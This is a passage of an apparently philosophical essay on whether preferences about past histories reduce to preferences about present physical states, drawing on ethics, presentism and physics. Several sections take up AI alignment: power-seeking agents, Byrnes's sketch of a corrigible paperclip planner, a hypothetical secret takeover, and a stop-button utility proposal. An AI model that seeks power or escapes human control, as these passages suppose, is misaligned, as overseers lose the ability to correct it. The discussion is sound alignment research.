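Time-slice rationality leaves open what a person's preferences are about, so it doesn't imply that they concern only present memory. Hedden's paper is about what people ought to believe. A person at one moment can want to have kept a promise or played a song, and that wish is a present mental state about the past.

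The view does weaken some arguments from exploitation. Suppose someone will update their beliefs in a way that breaks the standard rules of probability. Hedden describes bets that this person would accept at two different times, and that together guarantee a loss of $5 in return for a cent or two. He compares the earlier and later selves to the two suspects in a prisoner's dilemma, who each act rationally but both end up worse off. Gustafsson replies that the comparison doesn't carry over to money pumps. The suspects want different things, whereas the academic facing the dean has the same preferences throughout and knows what the earlier selves chose, so the academic's selves should be able to coordinate.

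Other critics focus on activities that take time. A review of Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of finishing a degree, which requires a stable commitment over several years. Abelard Podgorski argues that reasoning is an extended process with its own norms. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016), Hedden allows that there might be such norms, provided they derive from more basic requirements on what a person thinks at each moment. *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians* (Cassell 2025) challenges attempts to reproduce the usual rules for changing beliefs over time with rules that refer only to the present.

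### Lost, false and missing memories

The memory version of the equivalence claim fails if two histories that matter differently to the agent leave the same memory. Hedden discusses a clear case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, in which a fair coin decides whether a traveller reaches Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. Travellers who go through the mountains keep their memories, but those who go by sea have theirs replaced on arrival with memories of the mountains. Everyone in Shangri-La therefore remembers the mountains, and Hedden argues that everyone should be only 50% confident of having seen them.

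Someone who wanted to travel by sea can't turn that wish into a preference about their memory on arrival, because the memory is the same however they travelled. Ordinary forgetting has the same effect. Ten years from now, a person's memory may be the same whether they ate cereal or toast this morning.

Ngo anticipates counterexamples from memory loss and replies that they don't affect the overall point, and that anyone who worries about such technicalities must also deal with the reversibility of physics. This is a fair reply if the aim is to show, as Ngo wanted to, that an observer can't catch real agents in a cycle, since a traveller who forgets a trip still comes home physically changed. But it isn't enough to defend the equivalence claim, which covers every preference over histories, so even one forgotten breakfast is a problem if anyone cares about it. Relying on physics also gives up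 the main attraction of the memory version, which was that it needed no physics.

Some memories never form. A musician may skip a bar without noticing and afterwards remember the performance exactly as if they had played every note.

These problems combine in the case of Shah's musician, who wants to have played the whole song and not just to believe they did. When the song ends, a musician who played all of it and one who only believes they did may have identical memories. Shah's musician still cares which of the two they are. If they played the whole song and forgot it the next day, they would still have done what they wanted.

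One could reply that these two musicians are in different mental states. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that knowing something is a mental state, and that remembering an event entails knowing that it happened. On this view, only the musician who played the whole song remembers playing it, while the other merely seems to. Hedden rejects this reply in the case of Shangri-La, because even those who came through the mountains stop knowing that they did when they arrive, since they would have believed it even if the coin had landed the other way.

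The reply may work better for a musician whose memory is generally reliable. But it makes the present mental state depend partly on what happened earlier, so the state that was supposed to encode the past is partly defined by it. The musician could not tell which state they were in by searching their memory. They could ask the audience, but then the audience's memories, not their own, would distinguish the two performances.

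## The view that the equivalence is true but says nothing about what an agent cares about

Neither musician can remember whether they played the whole song, but in a closed system with a one-to-one law, the present microstate determines whether they did, even if the only trace is in the motion of the air in the hall. Some ranking of present microstates therefore matches exactly the musician's wish to have played the whole song. Ngo and Byrnes are willing to grant this, but they deny that we learn much from it about the musician, who cares about a song and has probably never thought about the motion of the air.

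### Ngo's two reasons for staying with macroscopic facts

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo limits the argument to macroscopic facts, such as who has read a book. No single macroscopic state is enough to determine whether the thousand-year book has succeeded, because there may be no trace left of whether anyone read it in some earlier year, or someone may have falsified the records.

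The first reason for the limit is that our expectations about advanced AI shouldn't depend on such low-level features of physics. If physicists announced tomorrow that the laws very occasionally merge two microstates, the equivalence claim would fail for some histories, but nobody would change their guess about whether the circular traveller will take another taxi. Physics does matter to predictions about AI in other ways. The speed of light, for example, limits what an agent can do, because it limits how quickly the parts of a large machine can coordinate. But a rare merging of microstates would change only how we can redescribe what the agent wants.

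Ngo's second reason is that if the objection from physics succeeds, state preferences have the same problems as history preferences. The main problem with history preferences is that Shah's construction makes any behaviour optimal. If physical laws are one-to-one, that construction can be rewritten as a ranking of final microstates, so the twitching robot maximizes a state preference too. Allowing only state preferences would therefore not rule out the robot's twitching or any other behaviour.

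This second reason works only against someone who brings up reversible physics to rescue coherence arguments. A philosopher who thinks all preferences are about the present, but has no interest in those arguments, could accept it without changing their view.

### Telling the truth now and the atoms of 2050

In the comments under *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes calls the equivalence an "irrelevant technicality". He gives the example of an agent whose decisions depend partly on a preference for telling the truth right now. Rewritten as a ranking of states in 2050, this preference becomes an unfathomably complicated one about the arrangement of all the atoms in the universe.

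Suppose someone asks the agent today whether a bridge is safe, and the true answer is no. A spoken "no" sounds different from a "yes" for a few moments, and then either sound becomes a little heat in the air. By 2050 the bridge may be standing or may have collapsed, whichever answer the agent gave. There may be no visible feature that distinguishes the microstates that follow from the truth from those that follow from the lie.

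The ranking is complicated only in the sense that a definition mentioning nothing but features of 2050 would be hopelessly long. It can also be defined briefly, by whether running the laws backwards from the 2050 microstate shows that the agent told the truth. This definition is short because it mentions what the agent said today, which is what the agent seemed to care about.

Byrnes mainly wants to predict behaviour. An agent that is good at choosing actions for their effects on the world in ten years will probably seek power, because power helps with most ten-year goals. An observer could predict this without knowing the agent's goal. The prediction is much weaker if the agent cares only about the world five seconds from now, especially if its goal changes every five seconds. An agent that cares only about what it is doing right now won't seem to pursue goals at all. Yet under a one-to-one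 law, the wishes of all these agents at any given moment can be written as rankings of microstates in 2050, so knowing that an agent has such a ranking doesn't help an observer guess whether it will seek power.

Byrnes accepts that some utility function over states of the world in 2050 would reward corrigible behaviour from now until then, but he says there may be none that anyone could realistically define.

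### Remaining in control and ending up in control

The practical case behind this exchange is Byrnes's sketch of an AI system that makes paperclips and stays corrigible. The system considers many possible plans and scores each one on how well it fits the idea that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips and, separately, on how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control. It then picks a plan that scores well on both.

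One commenter objected that humans winding up in control and humans remaining in control are both ideas about the future, so the system still cares only about results. Byrnes replied that only "humans will eventually wind up in control" is purely about future states. A toy model of the difference splits the time until 2050 into ten periods and sets cₜ to 1 if humans are in control in period t and 0 if they are not. Humans wind up in control if c₁₀ = 1, but they remain in control only if every cₜ is 1. Of the 1,024 possible patterns, 512 end with humans in control, but 511 of those include at least one period in which they are not.

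A state preference about who is in control in 2050 ranks all 512 patterns equally. But under a one-to-one law, some ranking of 2050 microstates separates the one unbroken pattern from the rest. That ranking would have to place two worlds differently even if they had the same governments, the same working off-switches and, if the takeover had been secret, the same history books.

The toy case doesn't address the hard part of deciding what counts as control. Another critic in the thread told Byrnes to write the proposal down in mathematics. Byrnes compares "humans will remain in control" to the idea of going to a football game, which combines what we do on the way, what happens there and what we expect afterwards. People use such ideas easily without being able to formalize them, and he expects future AI systems to do the same. His hope about what machines can learn is reasonable, but it doesn't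 show that a powerful planner would apply the idea as people intend. Byrnes himself calls the handling of strange new situations an open question.

### Imitating an agent that cares about histories

Another commenter in the same thread built the equivalent state preference from a ranking of histories. A state gets 0 if it appears in a highly ranked history and −1 if it doesn't. Because physics is reversible, an AI that optimizes for states scoring 0 would act like one that optimizes for the highly ranked histories. The commenter thought this would technically work, but only by "LARPing as a different kind of agent" (live-action role-playing). Such an AI would either take on the properties of the agent it imitates or be broken.

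In the bridge example, an AI with exactly the right ranking of 2050 microstates tells the truth today, and observers can predict what it does by treating it as honest. If the ranking is slightly wrong, it may have nothing to do with honesty. Moving a few molecules in a 2050 microstate and running the laws backwards would probably produce an unrecognizable past, in which the scattered heat never gathers back into spoken words. So even a small error about the molecules can make the ranking wrong about what the agent said.

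### What a state settles and what a preference is about

Neither Ngo nor Byrnes extends the derivation to other dates, but it works for any date, including one long past. If the laws are deterministic as well as one-to-one, a ranking of the microstates of 2050 is also a ranking of the microstates of the year 1000, each placed according to the 2050 microstate it leads to. A woman who wants her grandchildren to be healthy in 2050 therefore has a ranking of the possible microstates of the year 1000. Nobody would say that her wish is about the year 1000, even though the microstate of that year determines whether it comes true. By the same reasoning, the musician's wish isn't about the present air just because the air determines whether the wish is satisfied.

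A defender of the equivalence might answer that we can affect 2050 but not the year 1000. This is true in the ordinary sense of "affect", and it may be why the example sounds absurd. But a defender who gives this answer adds a condition about influence that wasn't in the derivation, and so concedes that a one-to-one law can't by itself show what a preference is about.

David Lewis's *Statements Partly About Observation* (1988) gives a more exact test of what a statement is about. A statement is about the 17th century, for example, if it has the same truth value in any two possible worlds with exactly the same 17th century. Lewis's possible worlds include worlds with other laws of nature. One of these could be the world Bertrand Russell described in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), which sprang into being five minutes ago with people who "remember" a past that never happened. Such a world could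 have exactly our present microstate. It would contain the homeowner's house, her building permit and her memory of mixing the mortar, but nobody would ever have laid the bricks. If she wants to have built the house, she prefers our world to that one. No ranking of present microstates can express this preference, because the present microstate is the same in both worlds.

The defender could apply the test only to worlds that always obey our laws, and the grandmother's wish would then count as being about the present. But if those laws are deterministic, the same restriction would also make her wish count as being about the year 1000.

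The argument also extends to things that never happen. The commenter who described the imitation also wanted utility functions that depend on what would have happened if things had gone differently. *Stop button* (2021), a proposal by a writer known as tailcalled, for example, scores an AI on two imagined versions of the world, one in which a human tries to press its stop button and one in which nobody does. Suppose people are so pleased with their AI that they destroy the button and never want to stop it. The AI scores badly in the first version, because nobody could have stopped it if they had tried. The actual microstate also determines this score, given the laws and a rule for imagining such changes. By the reasoning behind the equivalence, a preference about an event that never occurred would then also be a preference about present atoms.

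### Stolen money, Lincoln's pen and a fake Rembrandt

Moral philosophers have long distinguished between judging how things are and judging how they came about. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick contrasts end-state principles of justice with historical ones. Under an end-state principle, whether a distribution is just depends only on its structure, such as how equal it is, so my having ten and your having five is exactly as just as the reverse. Under a historical principle, it depends on how people came to have what they have. In Nozick's example, a million fans each pay the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain 25 cents, and he ends up with $250,000. If Chamberlain had stolen a quarter from each fan instead, everyone would have the same amount of money as in the first case, but Nozick would call only the first distribution just.

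Under a one-to-one law, the theft and the ticket sales must leave different microstates. That doesn't turn Nozick's principle into an end-state principle, because the difference might be in the temperature of a pavement, which isn't relevant to any theory of justice. Traces of the theft matter to Nozick as evidence. His theory also requires people to put past injustices right, so they need to find out what happened.

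Objects can have this kind of value too. In *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, Christine Korsgaard (1983) argued that whether we value a thing as an end or as a means is a separate question from whether its value comes from the thing itself or from something else. We can therefore value something as an end because of its relation to other things. Many philosophers had confused the two questions by assuming that anything valuable for its own sake must have that value because of what it is like in itself. Shelly Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Value*, gives the example of the pen that Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which may be valuable for its own sake because of what Lincoln did with it. A pen from the same box might write just as well without having that history.

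Nelson Goodman (1968), in *Languages of Art*, imagines Rembrandt's *Lucretia* hanging beside a perfect fake. No one can tell them apart by looking, though X-rays and chemical tests show which is the recent copy. Goodman argues that the difference can matter aesthetically even before we can see it, because knowing about it can train us to notice what we at first miss. But a painting is a genuine *Lucretia* because of a historical fact, that Rembrandt painted it. A collector who pays for a chemical test wants to know who painted the picture and probably doesn't care about the chemistry of the pigment. If a forger matched the pigment too, the collector would still want the original and would look for other evidence.

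These examples show that people value a thing's past, and that ethics and aesthetics have ways of describing this whether or not that past has left traces. The examples don't prove that such concerns are reasonable. Someone who thinks Lincoln's pen is just a pen can accept everything said so far about what its admirers value.

### If only the present exists

Presentism, the view that only present things exist, gives the equivalence claim unusual support. If the past doesn't exist, something else must make it true that Rembrandt painted *Lucretia*. Ned Markosian (2013), in *The Truth About the Past and the Future*, appeals to the present together with the laws of nature. If these are compatible with several pasts, a claim that holds in only some of them is not simply true.

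The logician Jan Łukasiewicz accepted a bold version of this in *On Determinism*, a 1922 lecture. He held that if none of an event's effects remain, so that even an omniscient mind couldn't infer it from what is happening now, we can no longer say that it took place, only that it was possible. He found this consoling, because everyone has moments of suffering and guilt they would gladly erase from existence as well as from memory.

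Some presentists hold that the present state of the world is what makes claims about the past true, and so also what makes a wish about the past come true. This is a closer connection than the equivalence claim needs, since that claim requires only that the past can be worked out from the present. But the wish is still about the past. Under deterministic laws, the same presentists can say that today's air and oceans make it true that it will rain tomorrow, yet a farmer hoping for rain is hoping for rain, and may know nothing about air pressure. Many presentists also reject this account of past truths, partly because it implies that the past can change when its last traces disappear. Most people who feel guilty would not think that destroying every trace of what they did would mean they had never done it.

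### Preferences as patterns of choice

A good reply to this view is that it assumes preferences are about something other than the choices they produce. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Paul Samuelson set out to describe consumers by what they buy, without measuring anything in their minds. On a strict version of this approach, to prefer A to B is just to choose A when B is available. If a ranking of histories and a ranking of microstates lead to the same choice in every situation, they are two descriptions of one preference, as 0°C and 32°F are two descriptions of one temperature. It would then make no sense to ask which ranking the agent "really" has.

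The two rankings lead to the same choices only while the agent's beliefs about the laws do not change. Daniel Hausman (2000) points out in *Revealed Preference, Belief, and Game Theory* that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, even though he would rather be alive with her.

In the two-bit lamp world, if the room starts cold, wanting the lamp to have been lit is equivalent to wanting "lamp dark, heat 1". Suppose the agent learns that it had the law wrong, and that the heat bit flips after every swap, so a lit lamp leaves the room cold and a dark one leaves it warm. This law is also one-to-one. An agent that wants the lamp to have been lit will still light it, but an agent whose fixed goal is "lamp dark, heat 1" will leave it dark. The defender can let the state ranking change with the agent's beliefs about the laws, but the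 rule for changing it has to specify which past the agent wants.

Byrnes rejects the starting point of the reply. A commenter suggested that an agent whose preferences cover only the next five seconds, and keep changing, hardly has preferences, because its behaviour is too incoherent to interpret. Byrnes answered that he means an agent that plans, choosing between possible courses of action by some standard. For him, the preference is that standard, "not something to be inferred from external behavior". Someone can prefer, in the everyday sense of the word, to hold their fork in their left hand without ranking the states of the world at any future date.

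On this view, people can investigate what some machines care about. Byrnes mentions MuZero, a game-playing program. Programmers wrote its planning procedure, which relies on learned estimates of what will happen and how good it will be. If a program of this kind checks each step of a plan for lies, its engineers have good reason to say that it cares about lying. A program that instead predicted the state of every atom in 2050 and looked up a score might make the same choices, but it would be a different machine.

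The answer is less useful for agents that don't plan. Byrnes and another commenter discussed a robot that only ever wiggles its arm. The other commenter pointed out that the robot's engineer may well have chosen its code for the results, but the robot doesn't compare options. If preferences are standards for choosing between plans, the robot has none, so the question of whether it cares about states or histories has no answer. If preferences are patterns of choice, an observer can attribute as many to the robot as they like.

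## Whether the laws of physics preserve the past

Ngo and Byrnes could grant that the laws are one-to-one because their arguments didn't depend on it. The equivalence claim does, and the approximate reversibility that Hanson described isn't enough. The claim is false if even two histories lead to the same present and somebody cares which of them happened. Whether histories can merge in this way depends on the physical theory, as does what a complete present would have to contain.

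### A mass that stops on top of a dome

In Newton's mechanics, the complete present is the position and velocity of every particle. The velocities are needed because a photograph of a ball in mid-air doesn't show whether it is rising or falling. Given both positions and velocities, the equations of motion normally determine the past as well as the future.

Mathematicians can prove that a state has only one past and one future if the forces satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which roughly means that a force may not change infinitely steeply from one place to the next. The philosopher John Norton, in *The Dome*, describes a system that breaks this condition at one point. A point mass slides without friction on a dome whose surface lies h = (2/3g)r^(3/2) below the top, where r is the distance from the top along the surface and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The pull along the surface is then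 √r for a unit mass, so the equation of motion is

d²r/dt² = √r.

A mass at rest on the top can stay there forever. It can also stay until an arbitrary time T and then slide off, with r = (t − T)⁴/144, without breaking Newton's laws at any instant. Philosophers usually discuss this as a failure of determinism, but the equivalence claim is about the past, so the motion has to run backwards:

r(t) = (T − t)⁴/144 up to time T, and r(t) = 0 afterwards.

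Here the mass climbs the dome, slows down and stops exactly at the top. A mass that is 9 metres from the top at noon and moving towards it at 6 metres per second arrives six seconds later. One that is 56 centimetres away at noon and moving towards the top at 0.75 metres per second arrives after three seconds. Ten seconds after noon, either mass is at rest at the top, and its state no longer shows when it stopped or which side it came from. Someone who wanted it to stop within four seconds has a history preference that no ranking of the final microstates can express.

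Whether histories merge depends on the dome's shape. Norton points out that on a hemisphere, a mass pushed just hard enough to come to rest at the top would take infinitely long to get there, so no histories merge.

Korolev (2006), in *Indeterminism, Asymptotic Reasoning, and Time Irreversibility in Classical Physics*, treats the Lipschitz condition as an unstated assumption of Newtonian mechanics and argues that the example works only if the dome is perfectly rigid. Norton (2008), in *The Dome*, replies that Newton's three laws allow the motion, regardless of what Newton's followers expected, and that adding a fourth law that merely required determinism would not settle which of the competing motions to keep. He also thinks that textbooks accept worse idealizations, such as tables with perfectly sharp edges, and that people object to the dome's only because they dislike the result.

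The philosopher David Malament takes a middle position, quoted in *Megascopic Quantum Phenomena* (2020). He doubts that it is adequate to say simply that Newtonian mechanics is indeterministic, or simply that the dome is not a proper Newtonian system. Malament also found a family of domes with the same property, which *Assigning probabilities to non-Lipschitz mechanical systems* (2020) describes.

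A recent result gives a stronger reason to doubt that the effect could occur in a real object. In *Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome*, Chen and Kuo (2026) replace the point mass with a rigid sphere. The sphere's centre follows a curve one radius away from the dome's surface, and near the top this curve is as round as a hemisphere. Chen and Kuo prove that no sphere, however small, can leave the top from rest in a finite time. By time reversal, a sphere also cannot reach the top and stop there in a finite time.

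The dome therefore shows that Newton's three laws don't guarantee a one-to-one law, but it gives little reason to think that histories merge in our world. Norton says that no such system could exist, because quantum mechanics forbids putting a mass exactly at the top and exactly at rest. He also mentions another exception, "space invaders", particles that rush in from infinitely far away. If this process is reversed, they leave for infinity in a finite time, and the state of the remaining particles may contain no trace of them. This exception also gives little reason to think that histories merge in our world, because it requires unlimited speeds, which relativity rules out.

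### One quantum state and many branches

In quantum theory, the complete present of a closed system is its quantum state, a vector that gives every possible configuration a number called an amplitude. The amplitudes determine the probabilities of measurement results. Between measurements, the state follows the Schrödinger equation, which over a time t multiplies it by the operator exp(−iHt/ħ), where H represents the system's energy and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Multiplying by exp(+iHt/ħ) undoes the change, so two different states can never become the same. Physicists call such a change unitary. If the whole universe always evolves this way, its present state fixes its state at every earlier time.

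Each person's life, however, occupies only part of the universal state. Suppose the homeowner let the behavior of a single photon determine whether she would build her house or hire a contractor. If the Schrödinger equation fully describes how the world evolves, the universal state now has a branch in which she laid the bricks and another in which the contractor did. A ranking of universal states can't place one branch above the other, because both belong to the same state. Her wish concerns her own branch, so the question is whether that branch's present state fixes its past.

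We can't recover the past from a single branch of the quantum state just by running the Schrödinger equation backwards. Suppose a photon came from a lamp and met a half-silvered mirror, which transmitted half of its amplitude and reflected the other half. If we run both halves backwards, they recombine at the mirror into a photon coming from the lamp. If we run only the reflected half backwards, we get a photon that came partly from the lamp and partly from the other side of the mirror, where there was no lamp. We need the transmitted half to cancel that second part.

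The physicist James Hartle (1997), in *Quantum Pasts and the Utility of History*, put this in general form. Let |Ψ⟩ be the initial state of the universe, and let P be a projection, an operator that keeps the part of a state that fits the present data and removes the rest. The present state of our branch is then

|Ψ_present⟩ = P|Ψ⟩ / ‖P|Ψ⟩‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector, so that dividing by it restores the length to 1. Let F₁ and F₂ be the projections for two future events, in the order in which they happen. The probability of both, given the present data, is

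p(future | present) = ‖F₂F₁|Ψ_present⟩‖².

For two past events with projections E₁ and E₂, it is

p(past | present) = ‖P E₂E₁|Ψ⟩‖² / ‖P|Ψ⟩‖².

The operators act from right to left. In a prediction, the present data act on |Ψ⟩ first, so |Ψ_present⟩ contains everything we need and we can forget the initial state. In a retrodiction, an inference about the past, the past events come between |Ψ⟩ and the present data. The initial state therefore stays in the formula, and we need a theory of how the universe began. We can't avoid this by assuming complete ignorance of the beginning. Hartle notes that this would mathematically amount to an infinitely hot initial state, which contradicts what astronomers observe.

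The same point applies to a single electron. *Quantum retrodiction* (Barnett, Jeffers and Pegg, 2021) derives the rules for inferring earlier quantum states from later measurements, using ordinary quantum predictions and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Suppose Alice sends Bob an electron whose spin points either up or right, and Bob's measurement finds it pointing right. A "right" electron always gives this result, and an "up" electron gives it half the time. If Alice sends both kinds equally often, the chance that she sent "right" is about 67%. If she sends "up" nine times in ten, the chance is about 18%. After the measurement, the electron is in the same state in both cases.

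### Several pasts for one present

Hartle's argument also implies that one set of present data can be consistent with pasts that are incompatible with each other. *Decoherent Histories Quantum Mechanics Starting with Records of What Happens* (Hartle 2016) illustrates this with a particle that can be in box A, B or C. It starts in the state (A + B + C)/√3, and a later record shows it in the state (A + B − C)/√3. Suppose we ask whether it was in box A in between. If it was not, only (B + C)/√3 would remain, and its overlap with the later state is (1 − 1)/3 = 0. The record would then have been impossible, so the particle was certainly in A. But A and B play the same role in both states, so the same calculation for B shows that the particle was certainly in B.

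Hartle replies that these answers belong to two different sets of possible histories, and that no single set with consistent probabilities contains both. If an agent wanted the particle to have been in A, and not in B, nothing in the theory could satisfy or frustrate that preference.

A past can also be lost. A magnet can split a beam of atoms in two by spin. While the beams are apart, each path has an ordinary probability. If an experimenter recombines the beams carefully enough, later data can restore the interference between the paths, and then there are no longer probabilities for which path an atom took.

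This matters little for the homeowner. Hartle calls the three boxes an artificial example, and the pasts that people care about consist of large-scale events such as the laying of bricks. The surroundings pick up traces of such events, so histories of them decohere, meaning that interference between them is negligible. Hartle shows that when histories decohere in this sense, some projection at a later time picks out each of them. The present state of the branch in which she built the house therefore differs from that of the branch in which the contractor built it. Given the initial state of the universe, a ranking of branch states can then express her wish. Hartle adds that these differences may be inaccessible or useless to human observers.

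### Three accounts of what a quantum state is

How much of the equivalence claim holds in quantum theory also depends on the interpretation. *The Quantum Mechanics of Cosmology* (Hartle, 2018) summarizes Hugh Everett's idea, from which the many-worlds interpretation developed, as taking quantum mechanics seriously and applying it to the whole universe. The complete present is then the universal state, and no information in it is ever lost. But this state doesn't single out one branch as the agent's own, so evaluating preferences about "my" past also requires specifying the branch.

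In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions, and the quantum state acts as a wave that guides them. The present positions and wave together fix all earlier positions, because two different arrangements of particles guided by the same wave can never evolve into the same arrangement. The positions also determine which branch contains the actual bricks. Of the three accounts, this one fits the equivalence claim best, although no observer can learn the exact positions.

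Objective collapse theories change the Schrödinger equation so that large objects do not stay in two places at once. In the model that Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber proposed in 1986, each particle's wave occasionally shrinks at random to a width of about 10⁻⁷ metres. The proposed rate for one particle is about 10⁻¹⁶ per second, or once in 300 million years, but a brick contains so many particles that collapses happen in it constantly. Among related models, continuous spontaneous localization (CSL) replaces the sudden collapses with continuous noise, and the Diósi–Penrose model ties collapse to gravity.

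Randomness alone would not erase the past, but different random jumps can carry different earlier states to the same later one. Each jump multiplies the wave by a bell curve that never quite reaches zero, so someone with a complete list of the jumps could in principle reverse them, but the present state doesn't contain that list. If a theory with such jumps is true, the equivalence claim fails as a general thesis, although most large-scale events would still leave plenty of traces.

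### Searching for collapse

Collapse theories predict slightly different results from ordinary quantum theory, so experiments can test them. In these theories, charged particles shake randomly, which should make matter give off faint radiation. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, looked for X-rays from the liquid xenon in an underground dark matter detector in Italy, which contains 5.9 tonnes of it. Using data from July to November 2021, they set the strictest limits so far on the standard versions of CSL and the Diósi–Penrose model. Their limit on CSL is a hundred times stricter than the previous best.

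For CSL, the detector sets an upper limit on the collapse rate divided by the square of the collapse width. The values that Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber proposed give about 0.01 per second per square metre. *Testing Spontaneous Collapse Models with Coulomb Mediated Squeezing* (2026) reports an experimental upper limit of 0.003 in the same units. The experiment is the first to exclude values in the range originally proposed.

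This does not rule out collapse altogether. The standard versions assume noise that is equally strong at all frequencies. If the noise fades above some frequency, the predicted radiation drops steeply. For example, if the cutoff is a tenth of an X-ray's frequency, the model predicts only about 1% as much radiation at the X-ray's frequency. *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026) adds that the standard Diósi–Penrose model remains possible if its length parameter exceeds 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, a few times the width of an atom. Roger Penrose's own estimate of how long a superposition lasts predicts no radiation, so these searches don't test it.

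Other experiments look for collapse more directly by checking whether atoms can remain in two places at once. They avoid assumptions about radiation, but their limits are much weaker. *A High-Contrast Bragg Atom Interferometer for Testing Continuous Spontaneous Localization* (2026) reports an upper limit of about 10⁻⁵ per second on the collapse rate for widths between a thousandth and a third of a millimetre. The evidence so far favours a one-to-one law for the quantum state but does not establish one.

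### Black holes

In 1976, Stephen Hawking argued that black holes destroy information. A black hole slowly radiates and shrinks, and in Hawking's calculation the radiation is random heat that depends only on the hole's mass, charge and rotation. Suppose either the homeowner's building diary or a contractor's invoice of the same mass falls into a black hole. After the hole evaporates completely, only the radiation remains, and on Hawking's account it is the same in both cases.

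The matter that formed the black hole could start in a pure state, which is a single definite quantum state, and end as radiation in a mixed state, which gives only probabilities for different quantum states. A closed system that follows a unitary law cannot change in this way. *Black Holes are about Quantum Information* (2026), following Don Page's 1993 work, explains that the same conflict appears well before the black hole disappears.

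Page considered the entropy of the radiation, which here measures how far the radiation is from a pure state. Suppose a black hole is made of 100 two-state units that leave one at a time. Under a unitary law, the radiation's entropy in bits is roughly the smaller of the number of units outside and the number still inside. It follows the Page curve, rising to about 50 bits at the halfway point, called the Page time, and then falling to zero. In Hawking's calculation, the entropy keeps rising to 100 bits. This disagreement is puzzling, according to *Energy Conditions and Quantum Information* (2025), because a black hole is still large at the Page time, so the ordinary approximations near its edge ought to work.

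In 2019, Geoffrey Penington and, independently, Ahmed Almheiri, Netta Engelhardt, Donald Marolf and Henry Maxfield obtained the Page curve from calculations that include gravity. Their method lets a region inside the hole, later called an island, count as part of the radiation. In suitable units,

entropy of the radiation = the smallest value of (area of the island's boundary / 4 + entropy of the matter in the radiation and the island together),

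where only boundaries at which this sum is stationary count as candidates. Early on, the smallest value comes from having no island, and the entropy rises as Hawking calculated. After the Page time, an island gives a smaller value. It contains the inner partners of the particles that escaped, so most of the matter entropy cancels. What remains is the area term, which falls as the hole shrinks. Later in 2019, two groups traced the formula to additional spacetime shapes called replica wormholes, working mainly in simplified models with one dimension of space, and published their results over the next few years.

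The calculations give the entropy, but they do not show the radiation's exact state or how the diary's contents would get into it. Much of the work also relies on holography, the idea that a theory with gravity is equivalent to a theory without gravity on the boundary of its space. *Making the Case for Massive Islands* (2025) notes that holography resolves the paradox in anti-de Sitter space because evolution on the boundary is unitary. But anti-de Sitter space has a different curvature from our expanding universe.

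*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) calls the question "heavily debated and inconclusive" but finds hints that information survives. Some physicists object that the islands appear only in theories where gravity's carrier particle has mass, whereas in standard general relativity it is massless. Others have replied to this objection, and the debate continues.

The equivalence claim could hold even if the radiation didn't follow the Page curve. Some physicists suggest that evaporation stops at a tiny remnant that keeps the information. The radiation would then never become pure, but the combined state of the radiation and the remnant would still be different for the diary than for the invoice.

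### No agent holds the complete present

Relativity raises a different problem, because it has no single "now". Observers moving relative to each other disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. The nearest thing to a complete present is the data on a Cauchy surface, a surface in spacetime that every possible path of a particle or light ray crosses exactly once. These data determine the entire past and future under the classical equations.

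Some solutions of Einstein's equations have no such surface. According to *On the Development of the Concept of the Weak Cosmic Censorship Conjecture* (2024), the standard models of an uncharged, non-rotating black hole and of an expanding universe have one, but the fully extended models of charged and rotating black holes do not. In those models, the state at any one moment does not determine everything that ever happens. It is doubtful that real black holes have the problematic inner regions, since the extended models describe perfectly undisturbed holes that have always existed.

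Even where a Cauchy surface exists, the data on part of it determine only a limited region of the past. *Hyperbolic Equations and General Relativity* (2019) defines this region as the events from which every path forwards in time, at or below the speed of light, must cross that part of the surface. Suppose the homeowner laid her bricks twenty years ago. Some of the light that bounced off them escaped into space and is now twenty light-years away. To be sure of recovering the event from present data and the laws alone, we would need the exact state of everything within twenty light-years, including that light. The exact state of everything within one light-second of the Earth's centre is guaranteed to determine only the last second of events at the centre.

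No agent can gather that much. *Asymptotic Structure and Bondi-Metzner-Sachs group in General Relativity* (2018) points out that to know the data on a surface, an observer would have to be in the future of every point on it, which is impossible in most cases. A report from twenty light-years away would take at least twenty years to reach the homeowner, and it would then describe a surface that was no longer her present. Some of the light may have fallen into a black hole. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, some regions are so distant that nothing happening there now will ever be visible from here.

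*Classical uncertainty in predicting the future* (2018) shows that an observer can still work out a past event from data on an even earlier surface, because signals from the relevant part of that surface have had time to reach them. But the observer is then calculating forwards from what they have learned about the more distant past, not backwards from the present.

### Which versions survive

The physics supports different versions of the claim in different cases:

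| Case | What the complete present must include | Which version of the equivalence claim survives |
|---|---|---|
| Newtonian mechanics | Every position and velocity | The full claim where the Lipschitz condition holds, but not on Norton's dome |
| Many worlds | The universal state | A claim about histories of the whole state; preferences about one branch also need that branch |
| One quantum branch | The branch's present state, with the initial universal state given separately | A claim limited to histories that decohere |
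| Bohmian mechanics | The universal wave and all particle positions | The full claim |
| Objective collapse | The quantum state, which omits the past jumps | None for histories in general; only a claim about events that leave distinct traces |
| Evaporating black holes | All the radiation and any remnant | The full claim if evaporation is unitary, which remains unsettled |
| General relativity | Data on a whole Cauchy surface | A claim about the universe as a whole, where such a surface exists |

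The limits from relativity apply in addition to the others. Even if Bohmian mechanics is true and black holes lose no information, the ranking that matches the homeowner's wish ranks states of the whole universe, and the part she can inspect may not determine who laid the bricks.

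## Whether readable records of the past last

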